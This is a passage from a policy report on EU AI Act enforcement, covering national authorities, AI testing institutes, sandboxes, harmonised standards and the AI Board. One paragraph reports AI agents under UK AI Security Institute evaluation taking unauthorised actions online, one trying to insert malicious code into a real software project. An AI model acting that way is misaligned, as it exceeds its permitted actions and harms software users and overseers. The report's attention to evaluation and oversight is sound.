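Most countries' arrangements are closer to Finland's. Cabas Arráiz classes 67% of the 30 countries as federated, meaning that they divide enforcement among existing sector authorities, and 26.7% as centralised. In a Commission survey, most of the 17 Member States that replied also planned to have several regulators, and only two had passed a national law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Most EU countries won't have national AI laws ready before 2026*).

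The labels behind these percentages are uncertain because sources differ on which countries are centralised. Cabas Arráiz counts the Netherlands as centralised, while the Future of Life Institute describes a Dutch draft law with ten sectoral authorities as decentralised. The Institute gives Cyprus as an example of a centralised country, but Cyprus is not among the eight that Cabas Arráiz names. Cabas Arráiz does include Germany, although the German draft law of September 2025 let sector authorities keep their fields, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Article 74 normally leaves banking and medical devices to their own supervisors, so even a centralised country is likely to have more than one authority that can test AI.

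The type of lead body also varies. The table groups the 21 Member States for which the Future of Life Institute could name a lead authority or single point of contact in June 2026.

| Kind of lead body | Both authorities designated | Decision partial or pending |
|---|---|---|
| Communications regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Other digital authority | Denmark, Malta | Netherlands, Slovakia |
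| Minister | Hungary, Ireland | |
| Consumer protection authority | | France, Latvia |
| Body created for AI | | Poland, Spain |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | |
| Data protection authority | | Luxembourg |

Communications regulators lead in nine of the 21 countries, far more than any other kind of body. Data protection authorities rarely lead, but several countries give them part of the work. In Denmark and Malta they are market surveillance authorities alongside the lead body, and in the Netherlands the data protection authority would share the coordinating role. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, some governments left data protection authorities out of their plans.

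Choosing an existing body saves time, but it is little evidence that the body can test AI. The Act requires "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and makes Member States report on them to the Commission every two years, but it does not require anyone to publish the reports. The Future of Life Institute's country table lists names and legal status but not staff numbers or budgets, so a country with a "clear" rating may still have few people able to run a test.

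### Testing capacity in five countries

Market surveillance authorities have broadly the same powers in every Member State, because the Act grants them. Countries differ more in where they keep their technical expertise and how closely they connect it to these powers.

France keeps the two apart but intends one to serve the other. Under a legislative proposal, existing regulators would enforce the Act, with the consumer protection directorate coordinating them. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, would supply them with methods. The government's enterprise directorate and its defence and national security secretariat steer the institute. It has four members:

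- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the computer science research institute;
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation.

INESIA's roadmap for 2026 and 2027 contains 11 projects, according to *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* in the French IT publication LeMagIT. One is to provide evaluation tools to at least 16 national regulators. Another is an open-source reference library that uses public content to assess detectors of AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A third, SEPIA, which ANSSI has led since 2025, begins by cataloguing known attacks on AI products and the defences against them. Its members will then develop security evaluations and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) for outside auditors to carry out.

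INESIA also plans to examine general-purpose models and AI agents, partly because outsiders now rely largely on developers' own analyses of the most serious risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. It intends to build test data sets and compare ways of reducing these risks. The tools, scripts and rankings are to be open source, so a regulator in another country could use them too. The roadmap is evidence of what France intends to test, but it gives no public dates for the most important results. The 16 regulators may adapt the tools or leave them unused.

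A German bill would make the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and other networks, the country's main market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026, but in June both chambers of parliament still had to pass it.

The second structure is DE-AISI, the German AI Safety and Security Institute. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create it, and the government formally announced it on 31 August, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). A ministry spokesperson had reportedly confirmed earlier in August that a core team was already at work. For now DE-AISI is a "virtual" institution that draws on existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which covers security, and the Federal Network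 Agency, which covers safety.

DE-AISI is to evaluate advanced AI models and advise the government, but has no regulatory powers. Proposals for its permanent form include systematic technical evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and of the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The government has not yet decided the institute's exact scope, legal form or location. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from the most advanced models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to study privacy, employment and public services as well (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

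If the narrower view prevails, DE-AISI will do little to help a German official check recruitment software. Interest groups argue that separating the institute from enforcement will make developers more willing to cooperate, because it cannot punish them. But the separation also means that a worrying test result may not lead to any action. Wählisch points out that Germany has not decided which authority can demand corrective action after the institute finds a serious threat, or when the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office must become involved. The Federal Network Agency's double role may make informal contact easier, but it could also make developers more guarded.

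Wählisch also discusses test conditions. In July 2026, AI agents being evaluated by the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet, where one tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Blocking internet access makes a test safer but may hide some of what an agent can do, so two institutes with different access rules could report different capabilities for the same model.

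Spain has put specialist staff and enforcement in a single body, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA), which it established in 2023, before the AI Act was adopted. AESIA is the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority, and other sector authorities take part in supervision. Unlike INESIA and DE-AISI, AESIA is a regulator, so a failed test can lead to an order or a fine once the national arrangements are final. Its early start gives it more time to choose metrics and test data before neighbouring authorities choose theirs.

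Ireland is a small state but divides the work among many authorities. Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. Four authorities, including the health products and communications regulators, designate notified bodies. Euronews (2025) reported that the government described Ireland as one of the few Member States fully ready to enforce the rules, though this readiness consisted of having designated the authorities. The minister responsible for enterprise is the single point of contact, and the government planned to transfer this role to a new National AI Office by August 2026. The Office would also coordinate the 15 bodies, which could otherwise each develop a different approach.

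Lithuania has a simpler structure. Its Communications Regulatory Authority is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and its Innovation Agency is the notifying authority. The country has also launched pilots for an AI regulatory sandbox.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Article 57 of the AI Act requires each Member State to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others. The Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

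The company and the authority agree on a plan for each sandbox project. The plan may include tests in real conditions, for example on actual job applicants. Two authorities could therefore agree to different tests for similar products while both complying with the Act.

When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help demonstrate compliance. Under Article 57(7), market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take such reports "positively into account". A lenient sandbox in one Member State could therefore make assessment easier in another, although the second authority still has to judge the product itself.

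To avoid fragmentation, Article 58 requires the Commission to adopt binding rules with common principles for sandboxes. The principles cover admission, procedures and participants' terms, and the Omnibus added governance, including the role of data protection authorities. They should make sandboxes more alike in how they are run, but they do not cover test metrics or pass marks. The AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, which national authorities could copy.

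Companies can also test in real conditions outside a sandbox. Article 60 originally allowed this only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, but the Omnibus extended it to products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The company submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law excludes tacit approval. The same test can therefore go ahead without review in one country but need explicit approval in another.

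Article 60a, which lets Member States write their own frameworks for testing AI in vehicles and other products under Section B of Annex I, leaves them more freedom still. The AI Act's requirements mostly do not apply to these products directly, but EU legislators are to write equivalent requirements into the sectoral laws in due course. Each framework must contain:

- a compulsory test plan, which the company agrees with the competent authority;
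- most of the conditions in Article 60, including informed consent and a limit of six months, with a possible extension of six more;
- effective arrangements for governance and accountability;
- a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

The first two elements are fairly precise, but the last two leave room for interpretation. Article 60a also omits Article 60's condition that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output. A national framework may or may not add it.

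Example (the frameworks are invented):

Suppose a company wants to test an AI system for delivery vans on public roads in three Member States. The first requires a safety driver in every van and counts each time the driver takes over. The second accepts a remote operator and counts collisions and near misses. The third has no framework, so the company cannot use Article 60a there. The results from the first two are not directly comparable, although both frameworks contain all the compulsory elements.

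The stated purpose of these tests is to verify that a system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, so such differences would affect the evidence of compliance. Member States can avoid them by adopting a joint framework. Notifying the Commission may not prevent these differences, because the article does not require the Commission's approval to use a framework.

### From organisation to test practice

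These differences in organisation, legal status and plans do not show that any two authorities test the same system differently, and how an authority is organised is a poor predictor of how it tests.

Example:

If a company sold CV-ranking software in Cyprus, Italy and Luxembourg, the communications regulator would check it in Cyprus, probably the cybersecurity agency in Italy, and probably the data protection commission in Luxembourg, under the draft law there. Their officials might look for different faults first, such as weak security or misuse of personal data, but all three would have to assess the same requirements and could hire the same laboratory to do it. The communications regulators of Cyprus and Lithuania could choose different fairness measures, even though they are the same type of authority.

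The same reasoning applies within a country. If the 16 French regulators all adopt INESIA's tools, they may test more uniformly than two officials in a single agency who have no common method.

Direct evidence on high-risk systems will not be available before December 2027, when authorities can start enforcing the requirements for those systems. The annual reports that market surveillance authorities send to the Commission could then help show how each authority tests, if they record the metrics, data and limits behind each check and not only the number of inspections.

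Other parts of the Act could provide evidence sooner. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since February 2025 and the transparency duties in Article 50 since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

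The marking duty would suit an early comparison, at least for the systems that the AI Office does not supervise. Several authorities could examine the same generated images and report whether each carries a valid mark. One authority might test the file as the software produced it, and another might first crop and compress it, as users often do before posting. If the mark survives only in the original file, the first authority would pass the product and the second might fail it.

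## How do voluntary technical standards create common methods?

A technical standard could settle such a question before anyone tests an image, for example by listing the alterations that a mark must survive. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. It sets "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems. By October 2026, however, only one of the standards the Commission had requested for the Act was in place, and it covers how a company organises its work. The standards on measuring accuracy and bias are still unfinished.

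### From request to citation

A standard that supports an EU law normally goes through six steps:

1. Request. The Commission asks one or more European standards organisations to write the standard. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that work together and whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.
2. Drafting. Experts write the text in a technical committee. The committee for AI is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
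3. Enquiry and vote. The national bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote on it. They normally hold a second vote, the Formal Vote, on the revised text.
4. National adoption. Every member must publish the finished standard as its own national standard, without alteration, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.
5. Assessment. The Commission checks whether the standard meets the request and reflects the law.
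6. Citation. If the result is positive, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Only then does the standard give a presumption of conformity.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the request for the AI Act covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

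Commission officials attend the drafting meetings as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but do not write the text and have no vote. The Commission assesses the standards using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main faults concerned the standards' level of technical detail, how they fitted together, and their structure and scope.

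The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content of a standard, but it can refuse to cite the standard. Even after citation, a Member State or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A national authority that finds a serious gap in a standard can therefore raise it through its government.

The fourth step automatically produces identical texts across Europe. SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a draft on quality management, states on its cover that it is identical to the European draft. Estonia's standards body, EVS, issues the finished standard as EVS-EN 18286. Market surveillance authorities play no part in this process, so twenty-seven identical national standards are not evidence that any authority uses them when it tests a product.

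### The first standard: EN 18286

EN 18286 specifies a quality management system, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its work. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one.

The Commission examined the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, and found it unsuitable because its understanding of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had earlier noted that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects people. If recruitment software rejects qualified women, for instance, the company using it could manage its own risk of a lawsuit well and still neglect the harm to the women, who lose the chance of a job.

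JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, which reached the Official Journal in a little under a year from the start of the enquiry.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Enquiry on the draft, prEN 18286, opens |
| 22 January 2026 | Enquiry closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard becomes applicable under EU law, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |

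The opening date comes from Longterm Wiki, and the closing date comes from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026).

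The process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one, according to Marcelin's timeline for the European Parliament, dated 21 October 2026.

EN 18286 changes testing only modestly, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces it with the words "This standard changes everything." Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Commission's request required the standard to cover procedures for examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, and how often the company carries them out. An official in any Member State can therefore ask for the same kind of evidence: a written test procedure and proof that the company followed it. But the standard is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely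 to set the right measure for recruitment software or a pass mark for exam scoring.

Example:

Two companies that sell CV-ranking software could both follow EN 18286 but test their products differently. One might compare the selection rates of men and women every month, while the other compares error rates once a year. If each has a written procedure, a fixed frequency and complete records, an authority could find both quality management systems in order. The authority would still have to decide for itself whether each product is accurate and fair enough.

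Under the Commission's checklist, standards should generally set requirements for a product's design and properties rather than for a company and its resources. A quality management standard can hardly do this, because Article 17 regulates the company. Common testing methods will have to come from the other nine subjects of the request.

### Why companies follow a standard they may ignore

A provider can ignore EN 18286 and design its own quality management system, but it then has to work out what Article 17 requires, pay for the engineering and the legal advice, and accept the risk that an authority will interpret the article differently. A cited standard reduces the work, expense and risk because the provider can follow its clauses, and an annex shows which legal requirement each clause covers.

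The presumption of conformity also shifts legal risk, because it moves the burden of proof to the authorities, as the European Commission explains. An authority can argue that the company did not follow the standard or that the standard is deficient, but either way it has to start from the standard's text. A national official who would prefer a different test has to explain why the standard's test is not enough, and an official with few colleagues and many products to check will often find it easier to use the standard. This is the main way a voluntary document for companies could make authorities' methods more alike.

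*Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a provider to apply part of a standard, but grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that" the standard covers the requirements. For example, a company that follows a standard on logging is not thereby presumed to meet the requirements on bias.

There is also some doubt about whether EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Article 40, in this wording, gives high-risk systems a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter (Articles 8 to 15), and the European Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC similarly describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission nevertheless examined ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible basis for a presumption under Article 17, so it evidently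 thinks a standard can provide one. A company that refused to adopt EN 18286 might argue the opposite. Before December 2027, no authority can bring an enforcement case that would settle the point.

### The drafts closest to testing

All the other requested standards were still in development in October 2026, as Marcelin reports. The table compares the position in December 2025, from ETUC's newsletter, with the position in July 2026, mainly from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet by Luxembourg's public quality portal. ("prEN" marks a draft.)

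| Subject | Draft | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Experts reviewing more than 400 requests for reconsideration | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229 | One part, enquiry planned for January | Three parts, in development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February | Not listed under this title |
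| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Working draft out for comment | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Rewriting after the Commission's review | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft expected within months | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft expected within months | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry planned by February | In development |

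Accuracy and robustness are the subjects closest to actual testing, but it is least clear which standard covers them. In December they formed the second part of the "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229. By July the framework had separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency numbered 18229-2. Portail Qualité lists only major standards, so JTC 21 may have moved accuracy and robustness to a document that is not listed. The same data sheet lists several related international projects, including ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. JTC 21 can adopt international standards if they fit the Act.

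DIN, the German standards body, published an edition of the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, dated June 2026 and now marks it as withdrawn, without giving a reason (DIN, 2026). A national body can withdraw one edition of a draft while work on the standard continues, so the withdrawal does not show that JTC 21 has given up the project.

After the Commission reviewed a working draft of the cybersecurity standard and listed the improvements it needed to qualify for citation, the drafting team began to rewrite it. This probably added some months, but a rejection after publication would have caused a longer delay. The Commission now plans to check every requested standard before the enquiry.

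### Will the drafts contain a metric and a limit?

Published descriptions of the drafts suggest that many choices will stay with the provider. The computer vision standard is to define evaluation methods and give guidance on how to "select, implement and interpret" them. Its international counterpart for language-processing software, ISO/IEC 23282, covers quantitative metrics and other methods. The standard on datasets goes further and defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness.

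The draft standard on bias is to define concepts, measures and requirements. According to ETUC's newsletter, it covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. If the final text keeps this approach, two companies could specify different biases as unwanted and test for different things under the same standard.

Much depends on how JTC 21 words each clause. The following versions of a clause on a skin cancer app are invented:

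- "The provider shall select a suitable accuracy metric and justify its choice."
- "Where a missed case is more dangerous than a false alarm, the provider shall report recall."
- "Recall shall be at least 95% on the reference data set."

All three would give the authorities the same text. With the first, an official can check that a justification exists but may disagree with it. The second settles the metric in most cases, although officials could still argue about which error is more dangerous. Only the third, which leaves almost nothing to judgement, would make verdicts similar as well as procedures.

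A standard for all high-risk AI can rarely set a specific figure, because a figure that suits a skin cancer app makes no sense for exam scoring. Standards for particular uses could, but somebody would have to write each one and revise it as the technology improved. Such standards also carry a risk, because if JTC 21 chose a poor measure, all 27 countries would apply it, and the presumption of conformity would make it harder for any one of them to object.

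A second limit is that the standards mostly set requirements for providers. They can affect what a market surveillance authority finds in a company's files, but they do not specify how many products the authority should sample, how it should repeat a company's test or what it should do when its own result differs. The planned conformity assessment framework, prEN 18285, is more relevant to outside testers because it covers the assessments that Article 43 requires before sale, but it would affect notified bodies more than the authorities that check products afterwards.

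### The exceptional measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided at a meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025 to speed up the work, with the aim of having the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two departures from normal practice:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finishes the six most delayed drafts. The working groups then receive them for information and final comments.
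- If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the national bodies skip the Formal Vote.

The two organisations say that when the vote is skipped, they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. JTC 21 is to start work on that version immediately after the first is published. Suppose an equality body points out during the enquiry that a bias measure overlooks women from ethnic minorities. If the draft passes anyway, the correction may have to wait for the second edition, while companies already benefit from the first.

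Before the boards met, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, had complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot see who the experts work for. The organisation asked for the publication of minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and for consultants to disclose their clients. The October measures, which the complaint did not address, make its concern more pressing because fewer people now settle the wording of the six drafts before the public can comment.

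CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are temporary, that it consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The Commission supported the boards, and at the JTC 21 meeting in November 2025 its representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. If they are right, the drafting group may save time on meetings, but it does not add any experts.

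On 21 October 2026, three weeks into the target quarter, the count was still one standard. EN 18286 is weak evidence that the measures work, because its enquiry was about to begin anyway when the boards decided.

### Who can afford to take part

The two sides in the Ombudsman inquiry disagree about who writes the standards. The European Commission cites a questionnaire among JTC 21 participants, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the committee as dominated by industry. The available figures cannot settle the disagreement, because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert may also have corporate clients. Counting experts does not measure their influence, which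 probably depends on how many hours each can spend on a draft.

Taking part in standardisation requires so much time that "only 'professional' standardizers can afford to participate", according to ETUC's (2026) slides for a CEN and CENELEC event. National bodies hold the votes, so an organisation that wants to influence the outcome needs contacts in many countries, and the trade unions do not have 34 experts, one for each member. ETUC can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it says this right has "limited teeth" and rarely uses it.

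The EU pays part of the cost. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, including AI, and gives the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million. A separate EU programme, StandICT.eu, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts on digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each. That may cover travel to meetings, but it is far less than a full-time standards drafter's salary.

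Groups outside big industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning. The Commission defends a central role for industry because companies are the main users of the standards and have much of the technical knowledge.

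National authorities face the same costs as the trade unions. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 meeting, so at least 12 of the 34 member countries had no participant. The Commission says it has on several occasions encouraged public authorities to join JTC 21. The Council of the European Union has published slides advising them to sit on the national committees that follow JTC 21's work, which would give them "early insights". An authority that helped to write a clause should find it easier to apply and may be more willing to apply it, but nobody has yet measured whether this is true for AI.

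### What national delegations were asked about gaps

The AI Board's sub-group on standards surveyed the Member States' delegations about which standards are missing and used the answers for a report on possible future requests to the standards organisations. Each delegation gave one consolidated response after consulting authorities, standards experts, industry, researchers and, where appropriate, civil society. According to the European Commission's page on the Board, the report analyses where respondents see a need for "additional or clarified standards" in the next 12 months.

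An additional standard is useful where none exists. If officials in different countries interpret an existing standard differently, clarifying its text would help more than adding a second document on the same subject, which could make matters worse.

The survey also records only one answer per country, which hides disagreements within a country, such as between a data protection authority that wants a common bias test and an industry association that does not. It shows what delegations want from standards, which may differ from what inspectors find they need once they have tested real products.

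Marcelin notes that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The AI Office will therefore have to evaluate those models without a harmonised standard for now.

### Where common measures and limits could come from

Another route to common methods is Article 15(2) of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes, which specialise in measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Two authorities that follow the same standard for how to measure may still get different figures if each collects its own test cases, but they should get nearly the same figure if they use the same benchmark on the same software.

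For recruitment software, a benchmark might consist of several thousand fictional applications, each with an agreed judgement of whether the applicant is qualified. Part of the set would have to stay secret. Language would be a harder problem, because Greek and Italian applications differ in vocabulary, school grades and job titles, and a translated set would be a slightly different test. The benchmark's developers would have to check that the versions are equally difficult before anyone compared national results.

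A benchmark would gain legal force only if a harmonised standard or a common specification referred to it.

Under Article 41 the Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has requested a standard and the request has failed, for example because the standards organisations refused it, delivered late or did not address fundamental rights sufficiently. There must also be no cited standard on the same requirements, and none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission could then set a metric or a limit without waiting for the national standards bodies to agree.

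The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It added that it might issue guidance to fill gaps. The reluctance is partly practical, because the Commission would need the same scarce expertise that JTC 21 lacks and would have to repeal the specifications once it cited a standard on the same subject. Companies might then have to change their tests twice.

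*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden, offers guidance on what an official should do during an inspection, which none of these instruments provides. It divides the Act's requirements into smaller ones and links each to activities an assessor can use to verify it. Two authorities using the same list would at least examine the same points in the same product. The list has no legal status and leaves some measures open, for example in its check on fairness metrics, so it would work best together with the other instruments.

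The table shows how they could fit together for the accuracy of recruitment software. The details in the second column are invented, except for the requirement.

| What an official needs | Example | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An "appropriate" level of accuracy | Article 15 |
| Measure | Share of qualified applicants that the software selects | Harmonised standard or common specification |
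| Test cases | 5,000 fictional applications, partly secret | Article 15(2) benchmark |
| Verification activity | Run the software on the test cases and compare the result with the provider's figure | Mapping of requirements to activities |
| Limit | At least 90% | Common specification, or the authority's own judgement |

Authorities could make progress without agreeing on the limit, which is the hardest entry to agree on. If a company declares 92% accuracy in its instructions for use but its software reaches only 75% on a common test that uses the same measure, officials in every Member State would have the same reason to ask for an explanation.

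## What do EU guidelines, codes of practice and the AI Board achieve?

Before officials check a company's declared accuracy against a common test, they have to establish that the AI Act covers the product, and their colleagues in other countries should reach the same answer. The European Commission writes guidelines so that all 27 Member States interpret the law the same way. In the AI Board and its sub-groups, national representatives exchange methods and endorse documents, and cooperation groups deal with products on the market. Codes of practice describe what companies can do to comply. By November 2026 these instruments had produced several common texts on what the Act covers, but no common method for testing a product.

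### Commission guidelines

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the Act. A guideline changes national practice only if officials consult it before they decide a case. If they do, authorities that might have read a vague definition differently work from the same explanation and examples, and a company can cite the guideline if an authority departs from it.

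| Subject | Status | Question for a national official |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Published February 2025 | Is this product AI in the legal sense? |
| Prohibited practices | Published February 2025 | Does the Act ban this use? |
| General-purpose models | Published July 2025 | Which company counts as the model's provider? |
| High-risk classification | Draft of May 2026 | Do the safety requirements apply? |
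| Transparency duties | Adopted July 2026 | Who must inform users or mark AI-generated content? |
| AI in products under Annex I | Due by 1 August 2027 | How does the Act fit with existing product law? |
| Monitoring after sale | Due by 2 September 2027 | What belongs in a company's monitoring plan? |

The first five texts mostly concern the Act's scope or what companies must disclose. The draft on high-risk classification is the most useful for market surveillance authorities. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), this draft consists of three documents and takes a firm position on some likely disputes. It states that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, that the provider's intended use is decisive, and that several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person count as one system.

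Example (the company is invented):

Suppose a company sells three modules. One extracts data from CVs, one scores video interviews, and one combines the results into a ranking. The company argues that no single module decides anything and that a recruiter always makes the final decision. Under the draft guidelines, an authority would treat the three modules as one system, and the recruiter's role would not change its classification.

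The guidelines also affect testing here, because they indicate that the official should examine the combined ranking and not only the CV module. They do not specify which fairness measure to apply to that ranking.

The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for this guidance. At the time, Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) warned that national supervisors lacked the clarity to classify systems consistently. The draft followed on 19 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

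Article 96 also provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which contain the testing and accuracy requirements. These guidelines would be the natural place to recommend measures for common products such as recruitment software. The Commission would have to be more specific than it has been so far, because a guideline that only repeats the word "appropriate" would not help two authorities agree on which measures to use.

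### Ten meetings of the AI Board

The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) give each Member State one vote. The Board aims for consensus and otherwise decides by a simple majority of its members, so 14 of the 27 countries could recommend a common bias test. No country would have to use the test, including those that voted for it. When the Board votes in writing, a country that does not reply in time counts as agreeing, so a recommendation may appear to have broad support even though some of the countries counted never studied it.

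The Board met ten times between 10 September 2024 and 18 November 2026, more often than the two meetings a year its rules require. It spent much of this time on organisation, strategy and national experience. In December 2024 it adopted terms of reference for its sub-groups and heard how Malta, Finland and Slovenia were approaching AI governance (European Commission, *Second meeting AI Board*). In October 2025 members discussed the EU's strategy for AI adoption and their difficulties in applying the Act (ERTICO, *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act*). In March 2026 they exchanged good practice on regulatory sandboxes and endorsed three sub-group reports (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026).

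Representatives of 26 Member States attended the AI Board's third meeting on 24 March 2025, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). They discussed scarce resources and the difficulty of finding technical expertise. Several asked for guidance on notified bodies, and several stressed that the Act needed a uniform interpretation across the EU. After the AI Office's safety team gave a technical briefing on recent developments, members showed a "keen interest" in closer collaboration on AI safety. No agenda item dealt with how a national authority should test a product.

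The minutes don't show which countries held these views. At the same meeting, the Board agreed that members who want a position on record must say so when they speak. A reader therefore cannot tell whether two countries disagreed about a method or had nothing to say about it.

The European Commission lists six documents that the Board has endorsed:

- an assessment of the code of practice for general-purpose AI;
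- an assessment of the code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content;
- answers to common questions about the AI Act and the laws on medical devices;
- an explanation of the standards for high-risk AI and their progress;
- a report on possible future requests for standards, for which delegations answered a survey;
- a report on standardisation work outside the EU.

None of these papers is a test method, but the one on medical devices comes closest, because a manufacturer has to comply with two laws for the same device and would like to test it once. The Board wrote it with the EU's coordination group for medical devices and plans to update it regularly. It helps two kinds of authority apply the two laws consistently. The three papers on standards may help authorities prepare, but they leave the technical choices to the standards bodies.

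At the Board's tenth meeting, Member States presented their experience with sandboxes, market surveillance and prohibited practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Commission also reported on setting up national frameworks for testing autonomous vehicles on real roads. Such presentations can change how another country works without leading to any document, though nobody has published evidence of how often this happens. The list of six therefore probably understates the Board's influence.

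At the tenth meeting the Board also endorsed new rules of procedure, under which members will elect a chair for two years. The old rules had set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for deciding how to choose a chair. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reported that the Member States could not agree in time. They needed more than ten extra months. A common limit for bias in recruitment software would be harder to agree on, because it would affect companies and jobs.

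### Cooperation groups and joint investigations

The Board's members are high-level representatives. Officials who work on inspections meet in its standing sub-group for market surveillance authorities, which also acts as the AI Act's administrative cooperation group (ADCO). The EU has such groups for many kinds of product. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance, these groups are responsible for developing common practices and methodologies, coordinating joint projects, and facilitating product evaluations, including test methods and results. No other body of national officials under the AI Act has such a clear mandate to discuss testing.

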